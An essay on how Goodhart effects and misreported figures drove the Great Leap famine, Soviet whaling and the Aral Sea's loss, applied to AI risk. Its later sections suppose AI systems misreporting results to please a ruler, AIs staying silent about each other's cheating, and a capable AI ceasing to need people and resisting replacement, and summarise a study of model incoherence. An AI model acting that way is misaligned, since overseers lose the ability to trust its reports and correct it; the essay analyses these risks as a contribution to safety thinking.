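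*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) explains that the state wanted 80 to 90% of whatever a collective grew beyond its own needs. Suppose a county grows 100 tonnes and needs 75 for itself. If the state takes 85% of the surplus, it gets about 21 tonnes and the county keeps 79. If officials exaggerate the harvest by half and report 150 tonnes, the surplus on paper triples to 75 tonnes and the state takes 64. The county keeps 36 tonnes, less than half of what it needs.

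By then, local officials could not easily admit that the grain had never existed. They accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes, detained heads of households and withheld rations.

### Allowing for exaggeration

China's leaders knew that the harvest reports were too high. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao an estimate of 425 million tonnes that allowed for exaggeration. Even the 375 million he guaranteed in the worst case was nearly twice the real harvest.

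Canice Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men" is economists' standard model of this problem. A worker whose boss judges him subjectively has a reason to report what the boss already thinks. A rational boss expects this and allows for it, so he isn't misled in any one direction, though he loses information. Fan and his colleagues think Mao allowed for far too little of this, probably because he wanted the reports to be true.

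Even the right overall discount for exaggeration would have given wrong figures for individual provinces. The 22 provinces reported about 417 million tonnes and had grown about 186 million, so Tan could have corrected the total by dividing every report by 2.25. But he would then have put Shandong's harvest at 22 million tonnes when it was 12 million, and Jilin's at under 3 million when it was more than 5 million. Jilin, the most honest province, would have looked like a failure, and its officials would have had a good reason to exaggerate more the next year.

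The government had also cut itself off from other ways of checking. It had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage. Newspapers were printing reports of record yields, and local statistical bureaus answered to the local leaders who were inflating the figures. Xue Muqiao, the head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial bureaus to report whatever pleased their leaders and keep the genuine figures in case the central government asked for them later. So provincial offices probably still had at least some of the genuine figures in 1959.

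### Ambition and fear

Several researchers have tried to measure how much officials' career ambitions contributed to the grain seizures, and the best-known attempt is now in serious doubt. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces by their leader's rank in the Party. *Displays of Loyalty…* (Farley, 2011), a blog post on its argument, explains the ranks. The Politburo had about 20 members, most of them veterans of the revolution, and outsiders could hardly hope to join it. Below it came the full members of the Central Committee, then its alternate members. An alternate could still be promoted to full membership, which brought much greater privileges, so he had more to gain from impressing Mao than a full member did.

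Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher than provinces under full members. They associated this difference with about 1.1 extra deaths per thousand people and concluded that rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate. This estimate seems to be the source of the 16% that Meng and her co-authors attributed to the zeal of provincial leaders.

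But the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that possible errors in the article make its core findings "unreliable". These include inaccurate reporting of some statistical models and mistakes in compiling the indicators. The original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis to check. Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) compared only officials who ranked close to the dividing line, and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the average one. Kung also wrote the original article, so this is not independent confirmation. It would be a mistake to rely on any of these numbers, though it remains plausible that officials wanted promotion.

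He and Wu studied fear instead of ambition. They took the number of people purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign from the local histories of 1,389 counties, then compared how counties with many and few victims changed once the Leap began. They counted a county as over-extracted if procurement left it with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person a year, roughly the official minimum for an inactive adult in a city. They found that a county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be over-extracted than one with 55, and that its death rate in a famine year was about 28 per thousand rather than 26. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had not targeted critics of grain policy, had no such relation to the famine.

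Two deaths per thousand is a modest effect in a famine of this size, but He and Wu think it may be an underestimate because censors removed many purge figures from the county histories. Officials in heavily purged counties were also slightly more likely to get a record yield into the *People's Daily*, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Hu, Yao and You (2023), in *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine*, found significantly fewer famine deaths in counties whose officials were serving in their home region. They also found that these officials applied procurement more flexibly, spent more on relief and persecuted fewer people in 1957. On persecution, however, He and Wu found no sign of a similar difference for party secretaries serving in their home province. The two teams may define "home" differently.

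*Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2022) is the closest thing to a direct test of Goodhart's law in the famine. Beginning in 1958, the central government gave most counties grain yield targets based on their location, all of which seem to have been unrealistic. Neighbouring counties could have similar land but different targets, so Liu and Zhou compared counties on either side of the boundaries between areas with different targets. They found that higher targets led to excessive procurement and more deaths. A target one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960.

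That is a very large effect. He and Wu put the average county's death rate in 1960 at 28 per thousand, against 10 to 13 in normal years, so a typical difference in targets would account for as many deaths as the famine added to an average county. An estimate from a boundary need not hold for the whole country. But the direction of the effect is hard to explain if planners' wrong ideas about agriculture were the only problem, because the land on the two sides was much the same and only the target differed.

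### Did the central government know?

Fan and his co-authors had no record of what each level of government believed in 1959, so they inferred it from each level's decisions. The central government decided how much grain to move out of each province. Provincial officials decided how much procured grain to sell back to hungry villages, and from 1958 they could do this without permission. The researchers used records from 1954 to 1966 to see how each decision changed when a province's harvest fell below its 1955–1957 average.

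The table gives the approximate response for every 100 tonnes of lost harvest.

| Year | Change in grain the central government moved out | Change in grain the province sold back to villages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1954 | 28 tonnes less | 22 tonnes more |
| 1956 | 29 tonnes less | 26 tonnes more |
| 1959 | No clear change | 15 tonnes more |
| 1960 | No clear change | 11 tonnes more |
| 1961 | 12 tonnes less | 5 tonnes more |

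Floods ruined harvests in several provinces in 1954 and 1956, and the central government responded by taking less grain from them. In 1959 and 1960 it did not respond, while provincial officials were still sending extra grain to the countryside. Fan and his co-authors conclude that the provinces knew about the famine and the central government mostly didn't. Their paper is a preliminary draft, but they found a similar pattern for those two years when they measured the famine by deaths or by births instead of harvests.

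The conclusion depends on the assumption that leaders who knew about the famine would have taken less grain. Fan and his co-authors defend it on the grounds that the Party's support came from peasants and that Mao knew famines had brought down dynasties. They also point out that he eventually reversed most of his policies. Still, leaders who knew about the hunger but put the cities first could have produced the same figures. The comparison with 1954 helps because it shows that the system could respond to a bad harvest, but Mao had not staked his authority on a miraculous harvest that year.

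A few local officials did report grain shortages in 1959, but the central government told them to find their own solutions. Several months later the officials reported that everything was under control, although the famine had grown worse. In October 1960 Mao learned about Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died. He then sent colleagues to investigate other regions and asked his own security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. He seems to have realized that he had been badly misinformed, though he could have asked the guards a year earlier.

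### Lost knowledge and Goodhart's law

Part of the incompetence was therefore a Goodhart effect. Reported harvests had been a usable guide to the food supply while nobody gained much by inflating them. Once Mao started rewarding miraculous harvests and punishing doubt, officials put their effort into inflating the reports instead of growing food. The central government also relied on those reports to estimate the food supply, so the same pressure distorted its beliefs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial Goodhart.

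The Soviet state ended up with worse knowledge of biology than it started with. Its own geneticists could have told the government that Lysenko was wrong, but the government judged biologists by how soon they promised results, and Lysenko promised them sooner. Any contest like this favours whoever is least constrained by the evidence, much as the auctions described on Arbital favour bidders who guess too high.

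After Lysenko won, the state got rid of Vavilov and many others who could have exposed the mistake. A false belief about wheat is harder to correct when the people who know how to run the experiments are gone. Xue's provincial bureaus could have sent their real figures to Beijing in a week, but the Soviet Union needed years to rebuild its genetics research.

Not every mistake was a Goodhart effect. The sparrow campaign and deep ploughing came from ordinary bad ideas about farming, which a government under no pressure might also have tried. The pressure does more to explain why such ideas spread across the whole country without proper trials, and why so few people reported that they weren't working.

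### One AI in place of a frightened hierarchy

An optimist could reasonably reply that all of this depended on many frightened people passing reports upward. A single AI that ran the whole chain would have no reason to seek promotion or fear denunciation. It could estimate a harvest from satellite images without asking a county secretary. Even without satellites, a competent analyst in 1959 could have tried to estimate harvests from weather, land and population, as Meng and her co-authors later did. A capable AI should do this much better.

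This reply is convincing if an AI runs everything, but less so if a person still chooses which AI to listen to. Peng gave Mao a mostly accurate account of the exaggeration, and Mao dismissed him. A ruler who can replace an AI as easily as a minister will probably keep the one whose forecasts he likes, as the Soviet government preferred Lysenko's forecasts to the geneticists'. Developers already train language models partly on people's approval, and AI systems sometimes misreport their own results. An AI in this position could know that the barns were empty and still report that they were full, leaving the ruler with beliefs as false as Mao's.

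The optimist can avoid this by supposing that nobody can dismiss the AI for bringing bad news. But the arrangement that best protects the AI's beliefs from political pressure also prevents people from dismissing it if it has the wrong objective.

### Hayek's problem and the planner's computer

A planner needs to know much more than the size of the harvest. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority can collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people who each know a little about their own trade, land or wishes. Market prices convey some of this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people who have never heard of the mine use less. Meng and colleagues use a related idea in their model of procurement.

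In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu allowed that AI may have fundamentally changed the situation, even if Hayek was right that a decentralized economy is desirable.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give the most developed argument that AI could favor central decision-making. They ask who should make decisions in an organization with a headquarters and local managers. For example, a farm manager may know from experience which field floods in a wet spring. He can't easily write down everything he knows, so it makes sense to let him decide what to plant there. AI weakens this case for local control in two ways. It can record his tacit knowledge, so that headquarters can own and use it without him. It also lets headquarters process far more information at once and so coordinate many farms.

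Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find that early evidence largely fits. They think some conditions and choices could still favour decentralization, and warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power. In his published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb agrees that they are right to draw attention to this possibility.

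However, neither mechanism addresses what went wrong in Guangshan county, where cadres reported more than two and a half times the real harvest. The size of a harvest isn't tacit knowledge, and it takes very little computing power to process. The cadres had reasons to send a false number, and headquarters would have received the same number even with a far better computer.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a version of this argument about AI in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Autocrats lack the feedback that elections, a free press and open disagreement provide, and their officials avoid bringing them bad news. Machine learning can seem to make up for this by predicting what people will do without letting them speak, but it learns from data that the regime has already shaped, so it makes the autocrat more confident in beliefs that were already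 wrong. For example, if police mostly search one neighbourhood, they will mostly find crimes there, and a program trained on their records will send them back.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A firm that believes its managers' inflated sales figures eventually runs out of money, so it has a check on its beliefs that doesn't depend on the managers. The Chinese state had removed most checks of that kind by 1959. Better computing will probably improve a planner's beliefs most where the data don't depend on what he wants to hear. Satellite images of wheat fields meet that condition fairly well, unlike a provincial secretary's report on peasant morale.

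Farrell and his co-authors wrote before ChatGPT and may underrate what a very capable system could do with bad data. It might notice that a province's reported harvests didn't match its rainfall, or that honest and dishonest officials write differently. But people would adapt, and an official who knew that the AI checked rainfall would invent a harvest to fit it. It isn't obvious who would win, but it would be rash to assume that dishonest officials always would.

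### Whose objective the computer solves

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, considers a planner who manages to get true figures for everything. It discusses the hope of some Soviet economists that computers could plan an economy using linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of outputs when labour, land and materials are limited.

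The first difficulty he raises is the size of the calculation, which grows much faster than the economy. A problem with a thousand times as many variables takes roughly 30 billion times as much work. If a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second, it would need about a thousand years for 12 billion. Faster machines and rougher answers would shorten that, so advances in AI are most likely to weaken this part of the argument.

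A faster computer doesn't remove the other difficulty. A linear program can't run until somebody specifies what it should maximize, including how much a tonne of steel is worth compared with a tonne of grain. Markets set these values by giving more weight to people with more money, while in the Soviet Union they were set by the planners' preferences. Shalizi argues that people disagree about such things and that no calculation can tell them whose preferences to use. Even a perfect computer would have given the invented planner who wanted only steel the plan that starved the dependents.

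A government's objectives also affect what it learns. China's government demanded grain and steel figures from every province but did not require officials to report starvation, and local officials did not volunteer news of the famine. The provincial death rates that researchers now use date from long after it ended. A government that had cared mainly about keeping villagers alive would have had a reason to count the dead in 1959, and might have discovered the famine much sooner, even with the same clerks and no computers.

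## States that foresaw the harm and carried on, and what stopped them

China's leaders could say in 1959 that nobody had counted the dead. The Soviet government had less of an excuse for two disasters it was causing at about the same time. Its experts had predicted that irrigation would shrink the Aral Sea, and its whaling industry kept accurate records of the whales it killed illegally. If disasters come mainly from false beliefs, as the optimists say, Soviet irrigation and whaling should have gone much better than the Great Leap.

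### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, in the deserts of Central Asia, was the world's fourth-largest lake in 1960. No river flows out of it, so its size depends mostly on how much water the Amu Darya and Syr Darya rivers bring in and how much evaporates. The Soviet government wanted the rivers' water for irrigation, above all for cotton. When it began building the 850-mile Kara Kum Canal in 1954, Soviet experts thought the sea was worth sacrificing to turn the desert into farmland, according to National Geographic's *A Soviet sea, killed by an obsession with 'white gold'*.

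According to the geographer Philip Micklin's 1988 paper *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*, Soviet planners predicted in the 1950s and 1960s that expanding irrigation would shrink the sea substantially. A number of experts thought this a good exchange, because they calculated that a cubic metre of river water was worth far more on a field than in the sea. They based this on a comparison of the income from irrigated farming with the sea's tangible economic benefits.

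Suppose a cubic kilometre of water earns 10 million rubles in the fields and 3 million in the Aral Sea. A planner who compares these figures will send the water to the fields, and unless he revises them as the sea shrinks, he will keep doing so until there is no more to send. Micklin reports that some Soviet experts accepted this outcome and thought it desirable, as well as inevitable, for the sea to end up as a small lake of brine.

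They also thought the exposed seabed would do little harm. They expected the salts that settled first to be fairly harmless to plants, and the more toxic ones that followed to form a hard crust that the wind couldn't move. Some suggested farming the seabed. A few scientists warned of serious damage, but the planners ignored them.

No crust formed. Soviet scientists first spotted major salt and dust storms on satellite images in 1975, and later estimated that the wind was carrying 43 million tonnes of salt a year off the seabed and dropping it over as much as 200,000 square kilometres. Some of the experts had also denied that the sea affected the climate much beyond its shores. As the sea shrank, the growing season in the northern Amu Darya delta shortened by about ten days, and cotton plantations there had to switch to rice.

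The figures for what was lost come from Micklin:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sea level | 53.4 m (1960) | 40.5 m (1987) |
| Area | 68,000 km² (1960) | 41,000 km² (1987) |
| Volume | 1,090 km³ (1960) | 374 km³ (1987) |
| Salt per litre | 10 g (1960) | 27 g (1987) |
| Commercial fish catch | 48,000 t (1957) | None (early 1980s) |
| Animal species around the sea | 173 | 38 |
| Irrigated land in the basin | 5 million ha (1960) | 7.6 million ha (1987) |

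Micklin thinks irrigation was the main cause of the Aral Sea's shrinking, though a series of dry years in the 1970s contributed. Farmers were already irrigating 5 million hectares by 1960, and the sea was still steady because the rivers flooded their deltas less and so lost less water to evaporation there. This saving reached its limit in the 1960s, and after that nearly every extra cubic metre used for irrigation meant one less reaching the sea. Micklin told National Geographic (2015) that the canals added in that decade were like the straw that broke the camel's back. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this extremal Goodhart, because a relationship that had held for decades failed once irrigation expanded far enough.

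*Asia's Environments* (2021) describes planners who could see the damage by the mid-1960s but kept adding cotton fields well into the 1980s. It says the strategy worked for them in terms of cotton output.

They also carried on after they had better information. In 1975 a commission concluded that at current rates of irrigation the Aral Sea would become a small, extremely salty reservoir, according to EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area*. The commission forecast a level of 46.3 metres for 1990, assuming farms would use water more efficiently. The actual level was 38 metres, so the sea had fallen more than twice as far as forecast.

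Farms did become more efficient in the 1980s. By 1987 they were irrigating 17% more land than in 1980 with 13% less water. But this probably did little for the sea, because much of the water that inefficient farms waste drains back into the rivers anyway. Micklin thought the rivers permanently lost about as much water in 1987 as in 1980.

The planners foresaw that the Aral Sea would shrink but not most of what followed. An optimist can fairly say that the salt storms and the shorter growing season surprised them, and that both hurt farming, which they cared about. Soviet researchers estimated in 1983 that 42% of the yearly damage along the lower Amu Darya was to agriculture. But scientists had been watching the storms for eight years by then, and the government went on irrigating more land.

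The Soviet state had a decent reason to let the Aral Sea shrink. Nearly 40 million people lived in the region, and more than 90% of the harvest came from irrigated land, while the fishery had employed about 60,000 people at its height. A well-informed planner who cared about everyone in Central Asia might also have let the sea shrink, but would probably have stopped sooner and done more for the fishing towns, whose harbours ended up tens of kilometres from the water.

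### Whaling with two sets of figures

Soviet whaling is harder to justify. The Soviet Union signed the 1946 treaty that regulated whaling through the International Whaling Commission, then secretly broke the rules from 1948 until the 1970s. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left 178,726 of them, about a third, out of their reports. (Their totals for the separate oceans give an unreported figure of 177,130.) The gap was largest for humpbacks in the Antarctic, where the Soviet Union reported 2,710 and killed 48,721.

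*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) traces the killing to the planning system. Whalers who met their target got a bonus of 25% of their pay, and those who beat it by 20% got 60%. The next year's target was often whatever the fleet had just achieved. In 1961–62 the factory ship Sovetskaya Rossiya and its catcher boats had a target of 128,500 tonnes and took about 142,000. Their next target was 138,150 tonnes, and they took about 154,000.

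If a fleet beats its target by a tenth every year, and each result becomes the next target, its catch doubles in a little over seven years, and no whale population could sustain that growth for long.

The targets also measured the wrong thing. The fisheries ministry ran the whaling industry and measured its output as it did for fishing, by the weight of the catch. People use most of a fish, but Soviet whalers threw away much of each whale, and rotten whales counted as much as fresh ones. Homans (2013), in *The Vanishing*, cites an estimate by Alfred Berzin, a biologist who sailed with the fleets, that Soviet crews used barely 30% of what they caught while the Japanese used 90%. The country had little need for the products. Berzin, in *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, compares this to factory workers who made metal shavings on purpose because the plan included a figure for the shavings left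 over from real work.

So far the story resembles that of the backyard furnaces, but the Soviet whalers did not deceive their own government, as Chinese cadres had when they sent false figures to Beijing. Crews recorded each whale's species, sex and length on a form called a whale passport. At the end of the season, an officer on the factory ship prepared false figures for the international statistics bureau, and the industry secretly kept the true ones for research and administration.

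The scientists on the ships used the true figures to warn the ministry. In a 1962 report, Berzin and his colleagues wrote that three humpback populations around Australia and New Zealand were almost completely wiped out. Officials stamped such reports "secret" and put them in storage, and Berzin doubts anybody read most of them.

Aleksandr Ishkov, the fisheries minister, understood the warnings he was given. Several scientists complained to him directly in the mid-1960s. According to Homans, when one of them told him that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales, Ishkov answered, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job."

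Some officials did object. In 1968 the inspectors on the factory ship Dalniy Vostok received two telegrams at once. One, from the first deputy minister, said that it was unacceptable to go on killing undersized whales. The other suggested that the fleet add 12,000 tonnes to its target. The inspectors gave the captains strict warnings, and catches fell sharply, to zero over one three-day period. After further instructions from the ministry, the inspectors agreed to help the fleet meet its plan.

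The fleets usually met their targets until whales became scarce, and Ivashchenko and Clapham think the large new fleets may have been profitable until the end of the 1960s. But an industry whose output is measured in tonnes of whale needs whales, so it seems odd that the ministry let its fleets destroy them. The planner in the invented economy wanted only steel, but he still fed his workers because he needed them to make it.

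The states probably carried on because nobody's career depended on the long run. Suppose a population of 1,000 whales can grow by 5% a year. A fleet can kill 50 a year indefinitely, which yields 250 in five years, or it can kill all 1,000 in the first year. Officials whose bonuses and promotions depend on the current plan will prefer to kill them all.

Rivals made this worse, because whales that a Soviet crew spared might go to a Norwegian or Japanese one. Dmitri Tormosov, another scientist on the fleets, told Homans that the aim was to take a share of the whales before they were all gone, and that nobody intended the industry to last. If he is right, the planners knew the whales would run out.

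### Smallpox

The Soviet Union also proposed the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, put the idea to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958, the year China began killing its sparrows. Member states agreed the next year, but progress was slow until 1967, when WHO gave the campaign more money and put the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson in charge. Smallpox was then killing perhaps two million people a year. The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977.

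The campaign also had trouble with a proxy. WHO first planned to vaccinate 80% of the population in each affected country. Vaccinators can reach that figure by concentrating on people who are easy to find, such as schoolchildren, and outbreaks continued in places that had reached it. Henderson's teams increasingly searched for each case and vaccinated the people around it, and they judged their work by how many cases remained.

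In India, local officials sometimes hid smallpox outbreaks because their superiors would blame them, much as Chinese cadres had hidden shortages. The eradication campaign sent searchers from house to house, and they found thousands of unreported cases. It also offered cash rewards for reporting new cases, whereas the Chinese state had punished people for reporting bad news. After the last case, WHO had independent commissions check each country before it declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

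The campaign's organizers knew it would do some harm. The vaccine killed roughly one in every million people who received it for the first time. In parts of South Asia, vaccinators used force on people who refused. Still, few people would now say the campaign should not have happened.

A bounded goal may partly explain why smallpox eradication succeeded. The work ended when there were no cases left, whereas a ministry can always ask for more cotton or a greater weight of whales. The sparrow campaign also had a bounded goal and nearly achieved it, but it went wrong because sparrows eat insects that destroy crops. Eradicating smallpox had no comparable side effects, because the virus infects only people and no crop or animal depended on it.

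A good objective probably mattered more. The smallpox teams were trying to reduce cases, which was almost exactly what people wanted, so the harder they worked, the better the result. Tonnes of whale carcass had no such connection with what people needed. A good objective doesn't guarantee success. WHO also tried to eradicate malaria but gave up in 1969, by which time many mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides. That failure left the world with a disease it already had, though malaria came back badly in places such as Sri Lanka.

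Outside checks helped the smallpox campaign notice when its figures were wrong. WHO also could not give governments orders, so Henderson had to persuade each one to cooperate. It is hard to say how much each of these advantages contributed, because the campaign had them all at once. But if its objective had been to use as much vaccine as possible, independent commissions would only have confirmed that it was using a great deal.

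### The retreat from the Great Leap

China's leaders began to change course in the summer of 1960, when the famine was reaching people they depended on. That June the Party's Central Committee warned that Beijing had only about a week's grain in store and Tianjin about ten days'. The leaders had no outside commission to tell them that the Leap had failed.

In November the government issued an emergency directive that let peasants keep small private plots again and reopened rural markets. In 1961 it reduced procurement, sent its reserves to the villages, allowed the communal kitchens to close and began importing several million tonnes of grain a year, mostly from Canada and Australia. Over about two years it also moved some 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside, reversing the recruitment of 1958. Steel had been the government's top priority, but to get people fed it had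 to let output fall by almost two-thirds, from nearly 19 million tonnes in 1960 to under 7 million in 1962.

Early in 1962 the Party gathered about seven thousand officials in Beijing to discuss what had gone wrong. Liu Shaoqi repeated what peasants in Hunan had told him, that the disaster was three parts nature and seven parts human error. Mao accepted some of the blame.

The retreat was limited. Several provinces had started letting households farm land for themselves, but Mao stopped this in the autumn of 1962. Liu lost his position in the Cultural Revolution, the purge that Mao began in 1966, and died in custody in 1969. The communes lasted until the early 1980s, several years after Mao's death.

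This is a fairly specific answer to Shah's question about why the dictators' policies had not been undone. The Chinese government undid the policies that kept it from feeding the cities and running its factories, and kept those it could tolerate. It reversed the famine policies under the same leader, without a foreign defeat or an election, so failure and dependence must have been the main causes. Mao's colleagues managed the recovery, but only because he let them. He had purged Peng Dehuai for criticizing the Leap at Lushan in 1959.

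### How the other disasters ended

Crop failures did not persuade Stalin or Khrushchev to drop Lysenko. He lost the state's backing only after Khrushchev fell and new leaders took over.

Soviet whaling stopped mainly because few whales were left. Berzin wrote that the illegal campaign ended "simply because we killed all the whales". The Soviet Union closed its land stations by 1964 and withdrew most of its fleets between 1967 and 1980, as whales became harder to find and some ships aged. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and the last Soviet fleet stopped in 1987.

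Other countries could have stopped the Soviet Union's cheating on whaling much earlier. Norwegian whalers accused it of cheating at private meetings in 1960, but nobody made the charge formally at the International Whaling Commission because they feared the Soviet Union would leave. Scientists had fired identification tags into two humpbacks, and Soviet crews later reported finding those tags in a sperm whale and a fin whale, but even this led to no investigation.

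Soviet reports also misled the Commission by claiming that the fleets were killing mostly male sperm whales in the North Pacific, when the fleets were killing many undersized females. To protect the males, the Commission lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres, which encouraged whalers to take smaller females.

Norway first proposed international observers on whaling ships in 1954, and the Soviet Union and other countries delayed them until 1972. Even then, the observers on Soviet ships came from Japan, which was buying Soviet whale meat. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catcher boats with a forbidden whale radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer. The crew needed about half an hour to cut up the whale. Soviet whalers illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year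 of the observer scheme.

Some of the damage has proved reversible. Using a survey that began in 2004, researchers estimated that the North Pacific had just under 20,000 humpbacks, up from 1,400 in the mid-1960s. The eastern population of the North Pacific right whale is down to about 30 animals and may never recover.

The Soviet Union never stopped draining the Aral Sea. Its main remedy was a planned 2,500-kilometre canal to bring in water from Siberian rivers. Mikhail Gorbachev cancelled the canal in 1986, a year after he came to power, because he thought it a poor use of money. Some scientists and Russian writers had also attacked it for the damage it would do in the north. Gorbachev's government did little else for the sea. By 2007 it had shrunk to a tenth of its original size, according to Micklin and Aladin's *Reclaiming the Aral Sea*, although the northern part, which Kazakhstan had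 dammed off, was recovering.

| Disaster | Did the state get what it aimed for? | Did anyone foresee the harm? | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lysenkoism | No | Geneticists did | Khrushchev's removal |
| Great Leap | No | Peng and others saw it early | Failed harvests and hungry cities |
| Whaling | Mostly, until whales ran short | The fleets' scientists did | Scarce whales, then outside pressure |
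| Aral Sea | Yes | Planners expected the shrinking but not the salt storms | Nothing, for most of the sea |

### Which of these would stop a capable AI

The table poses a problem for optimists about AI. The Soviet cotton planners got what they wanted and carried on longest, while the Great Leap failed on almost every count and lasted about three years. Failure stops an agent because the agent is falling short of its own objective. A capable AI with accurate beliefs would fall short less often, so if its objective left something out, it would resemble the cotton planners more than Mao. Optimists can reply that the harm would also be smaller without the blunders, as it was around the Aral Sea. But the planners there still needed most of the people who lived nearby, and a capable AI might not.

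The state's dependence on its people did the most to end the famine. Dependence would restrain an AI too for now, since people still build its chips, run its power stations and repair its machines. The example of the planner with machines showed that this protection ends once the agent can manage without people. Whaling suggests that it can fail sooner. The industry depended entirely on whales, but officials who planned only five years ahead had no reason to preserve them. An AI that planned further ahead would look after what it needed for longer, but it would also have more to gain from learning to do without it.

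Competition between whaling nations sped up the killing, though the nations did catch some of each other's cheating. The one body that could have restrained the Soviet fleets relied on the fleets' own figures. Several AI systems with different objectives might also catch each other cheating, but they might equally stay silent because they expected an accusation to do them more harm than good.

Succession depends on rulers losing power or dying, and software doesn't age. But companies replace their AI models far more often than countries replace their rulers, and a new model need not share the old one's objective. This may be the best reason for optimism, because a model that people can switch off is more like an official than a dictator. It only helps if people keep the power to replace the model and notice when they should. Ishkov worked out whose opinion could get him fired, ignored everyone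 else's, and remained minister until 1979.

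## Whether more capable AI systems fail by confusion or by pursuing the wrong objective

Researchers can give an AI system the same task many times and compare its mistakes, but nobody can rerun the Great Leap Forward to see whether Mao would have made the same mistakes again. If the system goes wrong in the same way each time, it may be pursuing something its developers didn't intend, but if its mistakes vary widely, it probably isn't pursuing anything in particular.

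Neither side of the dispute has said much about inconsistent failures. Optimists describe a Mao who was mistaken about furnaces, and pessimists describe a planner with no illusions, but both figures stick to a plan. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that capable systems might not act so consistently. His hot mess theory holds that as agents become more intelligent, a single goal describes their behaviour less well. A powerful AI that fitted the theory would be more likely to cause an industrial accident than to carry out a plot.

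His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But a large company can do far more harm than a thermostat, even if it seems less coherent. We also can't learn much about future machines from people's impressions of present ones, so the theory needed to be tested by measurement.

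### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, supplied one. Sohl-Dickstein, who works at Anthropic, is a co-author. They borrow a standard way of dividing up error from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. A score of 0 means the system always makes the same mistake, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

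Suppose a system answers the same exam question ten times. The question has four options, and the right answer is A. Each answer becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the option the system chose and a 0 for each of the others. An answer's error is the sum of the squared differences between its numbers and those of the correct answer, so a right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2.

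If the correct answer is A, a system that answers B ten times has an average error of 2, all of it bias. Another system answers A four times and each of the other three options twice. Its average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2², or 0.48. Six of its ten answers are wrong, each with an error of 2, so its average error is 1.2. The remaining 0.72 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.72 ÷ 1.2, or 0.6.

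| Ten answers to the question | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B ten times | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A four times; B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The system in the last row is by far the best at the question and also the most incoherent. This is partly arithmetic. If a system always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of the time it is right. For exam questions, Hägele and his co-authors mostly use a different formula, based on a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, but they report the same pattern with the squared version used here.

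Splitting errors into bias and variance separates consistent failures from inconsistent ones, but it doesn't separate false beliefs from wrong objectives, which is the distinction the optimists and pessimists are arguing over. A system that answers B every time has probably just learned something false. Planners who always overestimate the harvest have a large bias, and so does a planner who wants only steel, if we judge him by how many people he feeds. The measure is still relevant to the pessimist's argument, which requires a capable AI to pursue something steadily.

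### Thirty answers to each question

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The first three were among the leading systems when the team did the work in the summer of 2025. The tasks included very hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench). The team also asked the models about matters such as whether they would accept changes to their goals.

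The team collected at least 30 answers to each question unless otherwise noted. For the exam questions, it used ten sets of sample questions and collected three answers with each set. For the software tasks, it recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, for every model and every kind of task. One commenter on the paper thought this was obvious, because models take longer over hard questions and make more slips on them. Unless models were also more consistently wrong on hard questions, the share of error due to slips would have to rise.

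Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The cause might still lie in the questions, though. On many of them, a short argument can plausibly reach only one or two of the options, while a long one can reach any of them. Longer answers would then vary more whichever system wrote them, and the experiment can't rule this out.

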